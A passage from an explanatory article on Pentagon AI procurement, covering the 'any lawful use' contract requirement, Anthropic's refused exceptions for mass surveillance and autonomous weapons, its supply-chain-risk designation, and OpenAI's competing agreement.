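Two later decisions affect how well the procedure works. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut back its testing office, leaving fewer people to produce the evidence that the senior officials rely on. Under the January 2026 strategy for an "AI-first" force, the department is to add a right to "any lawful use" to its AI contracts, so suppliers are not supposed to forbid a use that is lawful and that the department's own policy permits.

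### What a supplier can refuse

In February 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's language model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but did not rule them out permanently. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant mainly for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

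The department had a reasonable argument about authority. Voters can remove a government but not a software company, and an army does not want to learn during an operation that a supplier objects to it. But Anthropic was refusing to sell its product for a use it thought the product unfit for, not trying to decide how the United States may fight. A company that knows its model's weaknesses is well placed to judge whether the model is fit for a particular use.

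Even if the company had won the argument, the limit would have applied only to its own models. A drone does not need a large language model to find its targets, since the software reportedly used in Russia's V2U runs on a small commercial module. A government can also change suppliers. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within days and published one of the terms, which bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The directive requires human judgment but not necessarily human control of the weapon, so the clause, read literally, may restrict very little.
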